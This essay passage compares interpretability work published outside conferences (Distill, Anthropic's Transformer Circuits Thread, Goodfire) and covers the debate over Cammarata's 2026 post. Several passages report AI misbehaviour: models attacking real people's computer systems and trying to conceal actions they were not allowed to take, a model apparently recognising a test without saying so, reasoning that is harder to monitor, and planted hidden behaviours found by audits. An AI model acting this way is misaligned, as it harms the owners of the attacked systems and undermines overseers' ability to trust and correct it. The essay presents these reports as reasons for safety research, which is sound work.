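Conference papers alone cannot show how conferences changed the field, because nobody knows what the same researchers would have written otherwise. The closest comparison is work that researchers published elsewhere, mainly in the online journal Distill and on the websites of Anthropic and Goodfire, an interpretability startup. If academic rewards pushed the field towards new methods and small gains, this work should contain more long case studies and fewer small improvements.

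### A journal with its own rules

Distill published interactive articles about machine learning, including Chris Olah's 2020 series on circuits. Its articles did not have to follow the format of a conference paper, but they were peer reviewed. Distill handled reviews through the code-hosting site GitHub, made the reviews of every published article public, and continued to review articles after publication.

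Distill (2018) was content to remain a small, "bespoke" journal, and saw its main service as "legitimizing non-traditional research artifacts". An interactive diagram needs legitimizing only if somebody is counting publications, so Distill was partly a way to get academic credit for unusual work. Because the journal was small, editors and authors often knew each other, and it often had to bring in independent editors.

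Writing for Distill was slow. In *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, Greydanus (2020) describes preparing an article on how AI systems learn to predict future rewards. He reread a textbook, watched a lecture course, and deleted the whole draft and started again a couple of times. Olah told him that Distill gave priority to scientific questions about deep learning because "there is so much more to a neural network than its test loss". Greydanus thought the effort made him a better researcher, but a student who needed several papers for a thesis might not have had time for it.

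When Distill (2021) announced a hiatus, its editors were also no longer sure that running a journal made more sense than encouraging authors to publish their own work. The journal created "a great deal of structural friction" and made it hard for them to concentrate on what they cared about. Distill has not reopened. The editors objected to the work of running any journal, even one whose rules they had written, so Distill did not end because it lost out to the conferences.

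### Small case studies and small improvements

Olah's group at Anthropic self-publishes long articles and informal updates in its Transformer Circuits Thread. The group asks readers to treat the updates like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and says it will probably never write papers about some of the results.

Some updates are small case studies. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated how pressure from harmful content affects the answers that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, gives to multiple-choice questions. The model's accuracy fell from 100% to 48.1%, and the researchers brought it back to 93%. An academic with a result of this size would have had to expand it into a full paper or accept very little credit.

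Other updates look just like the work that critics blame on conferences. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the Jacobian lens, a technique the Anthropic team had introduced for reading which concepts a model represents at its middle layers. A Jacobian measures how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. The original lens averages Jacobians over many positions in a text, but some positions add a lot of noise. The new version, the J++ lens, sorts activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. It also uses an improvement from another variant, the R-lens, and filters out misleading words. In the researchers' tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens.

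The J++ lens appeared in an informal note on a company website, so nobody had to persuade a reviewer that it was new enough. If a doctoral student had submitted it to ICML, critics would probably have called it an incremental method paper. Kola Ayonrinde led the project in Anthropic's Fellows Program, and a fellow may still want a research record, so career rewards are not entirely absent.

The Thread's longer articles also include method papers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. The paper measures how informative the descriptions became during training in three Claude models. It also uses an automated benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned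 model, and agents with the new tool did better than the baselines.

The article includes a new technique, a benchmark and baselines, as a conference reviewer would expect. It also contains case studies from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, including cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers checked these cases with independent methods. Anthropic's researchers were still interested in techniques and scores even though they didn't need an accepted paper, but not needing one may have given them more room to show what a technique was useful for.

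### Looking before measuring

Olah and a colleague, Adam Jermyn, explained the reasoning behind much of this work in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024). They argue that interpretability is too young to rely mainly on numbers. Biologists had to discover cells by looking before anyone could use a white blood cell count in medicine. Interpretability researchers still disagree about whether "feature" is the right basic concept, so they often can't be sure what a score measures.

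Their standard warning against relying on summary statistics alone is Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with nearly the same means, standard deviations and correlation. On a graph, one looks like a rough line and another like a smooth curve, while in the other two a single stray point distorts the correlation.

Olah and Jermyn complain that some papers define a metric, say that it corresponds to an interesting property, and then measure it with great care. The error bars can be correct even when the metric has little to do with the property. They describe a mistake of their own from a study of tanh regularization, a change to how researchers train sparse dictionaries. The summary statistics looked promising, and the team realised they were misleading only when it looked at the features themselves.

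A single number works best when researchers have a short list of explanations and the number can distinguish between them. In physics, an experiment on gravitational waves might compare general relativity with one rival theory. A physicist in the 1800s who wanted to know why the Sun shines would not have had nuclear fusion on the list. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability researchers are in a position similar to that physicist's, and need richer observations to learn which explanations to consider.

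Part of the essay comes close to complaining about publication incentives. Olah and Jermyn write that summary statistics are popular because they are easy to defend, since a scientist who presents data in a familiar format is "in the very worst case still doing science". They also blame the format of papers. An ordinary line plot needs one number per point, while a researcher who wants to show thousands of features usually has to build a custom interactive display. But they attribute these habits to training in mature sciences and don't single out conference reviewers.

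To replace statistical significance, they propose the "signal of structure". A researcher should trust a pattern if it is far too complex to be noise and could not have come from the measuring instrument or any other outside source. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope, the pattern was convincing even if he had looked at hundreds of dull things first. They think the weights connecting curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014, are equally convincing.

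This safeguard is weaker than it sounds. Olah and Jermyn concede that people fool themselves very easily with qualitative evidence, and that some saliency maps look richly structured only because they copy the structure of the input image. Language models have the same problem. Many of the features that Heap and colleagues found in random networks would have impressed anyone browsing them. Olah and Jermyn ask researchers to rule out other sources of structure, but in this case doing so required a quantitative control experiment.

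A pattern can also be real and still support the wrong explanation, and Olah's own early work may be an example.

### Tracing thoughts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's best-known long case study is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and others published on the Thread in March 2025. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial product, handled tasks such as arithmetic, translation, medical diagnosis and refusing harmful requests. Using Anthropic's circuit-tracing method, which works on a readable substitute for parts of the model, they drew a graph of how features affected each other on a particular prompt. Then they suppressed or swapped features in the real model to check the graph's predictions.

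In one prompt, the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Texas becoming active as an intermediate step and leading to the answer, Austin. When the researchers swapped in features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model reasons in two steps here, although the graph also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

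Another prompt asked for a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and features for "rabbit" became active before the model began the second line, which ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the model to improvise the rhyme. A benchmark based on what researchers already expected would probably not have tested for planning.

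The team reported that the method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. The substitute model can also work differently from the real one, so the experiments on the real model are important.

The study is longer and more loosely organized than a conference paper, and it covers topics that reviewers might have wanted in separate papers. Even at Anthropic, though, the case study came out together with a paper by the same team describing the circuit-tracing method, which was also new.

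### A second look at Inception v1

Nick Cammarata worked with Olah on InceptionV1 at OpenAI and is now at Goodfire. In October 2026 he published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 26,000-word post that reverses some of his and Olah's best-known conclusions. The post argues that Cammarata and much of the field misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons.

The most famous example was a neuron that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. *推翻一切！* (Gao Yunyi, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone, explains how Cammarata re-examined it. Researchers used to study such a neuron by generating the image that activated it most strongly. Because the model had trained on so many pictures of cats and dogs, these images were often full of whiskers and fur, so people concluded that the neuron responded to animals.

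Cammarata's team changed the method so that generated images had to activate the network along the same paths as real photographs. It also looked at what suppressed the neuron most strongly. Fox faces, flames, the pointed fronts of cars and V-shaped jets of water all activated the neuron, while round objects suppressed it. The neuron seems to detect V shapes, which explains why both cats and cars activate it.

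*Zoom In*, published in Distill in 2020 by Olah, Cammarata and others, provides another example. It described a car detector that seemed to spread its signal over a group of unrelated dog neurons, and suggested that the network stored the car signal there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. According to Gao Yunyi, his team traced the circuit, removed parts of it, and found that the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, whether dogs or cars.

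Cammarata writes that this was the only circuit of its kind that he and Olah showed, and the only one he ever saw. The connections were real, but the explanation was apparently wrong, and that explanation influenced the field for six years. This complicates Olah and Jermyn's claim that a striking enough pattern counts as evidence even when researchers have picked out the best example, because such a pattern can be evidence that something is there and still mislead people about what it is.

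Cammarata also tested his view by retraining the network. In the original model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of them were. His team also cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network again from scratch. Each neuron in the smaller layer responded to a broader but still sensible group of features. One, for example, combined ten detectors for curves at different angles. If networks pack unrelated concepts together when they have too few neurons, the neurons in this layer should have mixed unrelated features.

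He thinks most of the remaining confusion comes from the way neurons develop during training, which he calls recursive generalization. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these patterns were unrelated.

The post extends the claim to modern language models, with less evidence. In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata's team treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% had one main job. Another 7% had two related jobs, and the team did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could explain only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. He acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for weak activations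 and on what counts as a single job. The second choice matters a great deal, because the description "V shapes" turns two jobs into one, and a broad enough description would let almost any neuron pass.

If Cammarata is right, a mistaken belief could also help explain the field's interest in new methods. Researchers who thought neurons were hopelessly tangled had to find a tool to untangle them before they could study circuits. That belief could have led them to write many of the SAE papers, whatever reviewers wanted.

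### How critics responded

The post spread quickly, and admirers called it a major moment in the history of science. But according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026), Christopher Potts regarded the post as little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's computation, and objected that the post misleads the public about the field's progress. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall outlook much.

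Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% refer to different achievements. Cammarata estimates how many neurons a person can describe. Hilton's organisation wants explanations good enough to calculate a network's accuracy from its weights, and it has not managed this even for a network with 432 parameters. A person could describe every neuron in a network without being able to explain how the neurons work together. Cammarata says that some people have taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

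In November, Curt Tigges and others at Goodfire released a technical paper to accompany the post, giving other researchers something more precise to test. The forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises the paper's three arguments: a model can do without most of its neurons at any given moment, most neurons have a single combination of context and function, and automatically written descriptions of neurons predict what the neurons do. It praises the work but points out that nobody knows whether the techniques apply to companies' private models.

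Goodfire's researchers kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the parts of a model that were in use, and its loss rose by just 2.9%. According to a pseudonymous follow-up, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), the evidence that a model uses few neurons at a time came from this one model. The follow-up measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%.

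In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons for each token and the largest needed 21.5%. The largest model has roughly 35 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many for each token. The smaller share seems to support Cammarata, but anyone explaining a single prediction in full would have far more neurons to cover in the largest model, even if every neuron had a clear meaning.

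In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied whether individual neurons are useful for safety. They did the work in Anthropic's Fellows Program and don't present it as a reply to Cammarata. In open models, neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had altered. Single neurons therefore look more useful than many people had assumed, but trained tools are still needed.

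All this happened within about six weeks of Cammarata's post, sooner than a typical conference would have returned its first reviews. But the early criticism was mostly opinion, and nobody could require Cammarata to answer it. A reviewer might well have asked him to publish the technical evidence for language models before using such a sweeping title.

### Anthropic changes direction

By the end of 2026, Anthropic's team had moved away from the kind of research that made the Thread famous. On December 3, Lindsey wrote that the team's main aim had historically been to understand fully how neural networks work, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, it had turned to research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier.

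Lindsey's reasons come from changes in the models. Developers often look for dangerous behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, which works only if the model writes down what it is thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic therefore wants better ways to monitor activations.

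The company also has more misbehaviour to investigate. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. To explain such an incident, investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" or what in its situation led it to act. Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability, and the team has recently put a lot of work into them.

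The team still does basic research. It studies how models think and generalise from their training, but at several levels of detail instead of always trying to break a network into its smallest parts. Some of the new investigations of incidents may become excellent case studies, since each incident is a particular behaviour in a particular model. But long-term reverse engineering is no longer the team's main aim, and the team had no need to please reviewers, so a similar change at universities would not by itself show that reviewers were responsible.

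### How fair is the comparison?

Anthropic's researchers had a large staff and access to private models, as well as freedom from conference publishing. The article on natural language autoencoders has 20 authors, who could study Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The Haiku study required the private weights of a commercial model. A university group couldn't have done either project, even if it didn't need to publish.

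These researchers also faced different pressures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that customers avoid AI in some high-stakes work because nobody can set firm limits on its mistakes, and that the law can rule it out for mortgage assessments because those decisions must be explainable. Interpretability could therefore help Anthropic sell its models as well as make them safer. A researcher at a company may choose topics freely, but managers and colleagues are likely to notice which ones help the business.

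Goodfire had more immediate reasons to welcome good news about interpretability. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with the startup about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. These talks don't show that money influenced Cammarata's conclusions. He had spent years as a pessimist about detailed understanding, and his new conclusions could undermine his own earlier findings. But a result that attracts attention can be worth a lot to a startup, as an accepted paper is to a student.

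Surprising claims get more attention online too. Cammarata's post went viral, while the test on 23 models had no comments in its first days on LessWrong. Conferences draw a similar complaint, that they reward bold new findings and neglect the people who check them.

The people who can ignore conferences are also unusual. Olah and Cammarata already had large audiences, so a long post on a website could do more for them than a conference paper. A student who published the same post might have found few readers. People who love long case studies may also seek the few jobs that allow such work, in which case the Thread shows what those people like to do rather than what an average academic would do with more freedom.

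Following the same researchers from one setting to another would be more informative, because it avoids comparing different people. For example, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels led *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, the ICML paper that checked an existing method. Kantamneni then helped lead the work at Anthropic on natural language autoencoders, a new method. If conferences reward new methods and companies leave room for patient checking, we would expect the new method to come from the conference paper and the checking to happen at the company. One person's career proves very little, though, especially since the later project had a much larger team.
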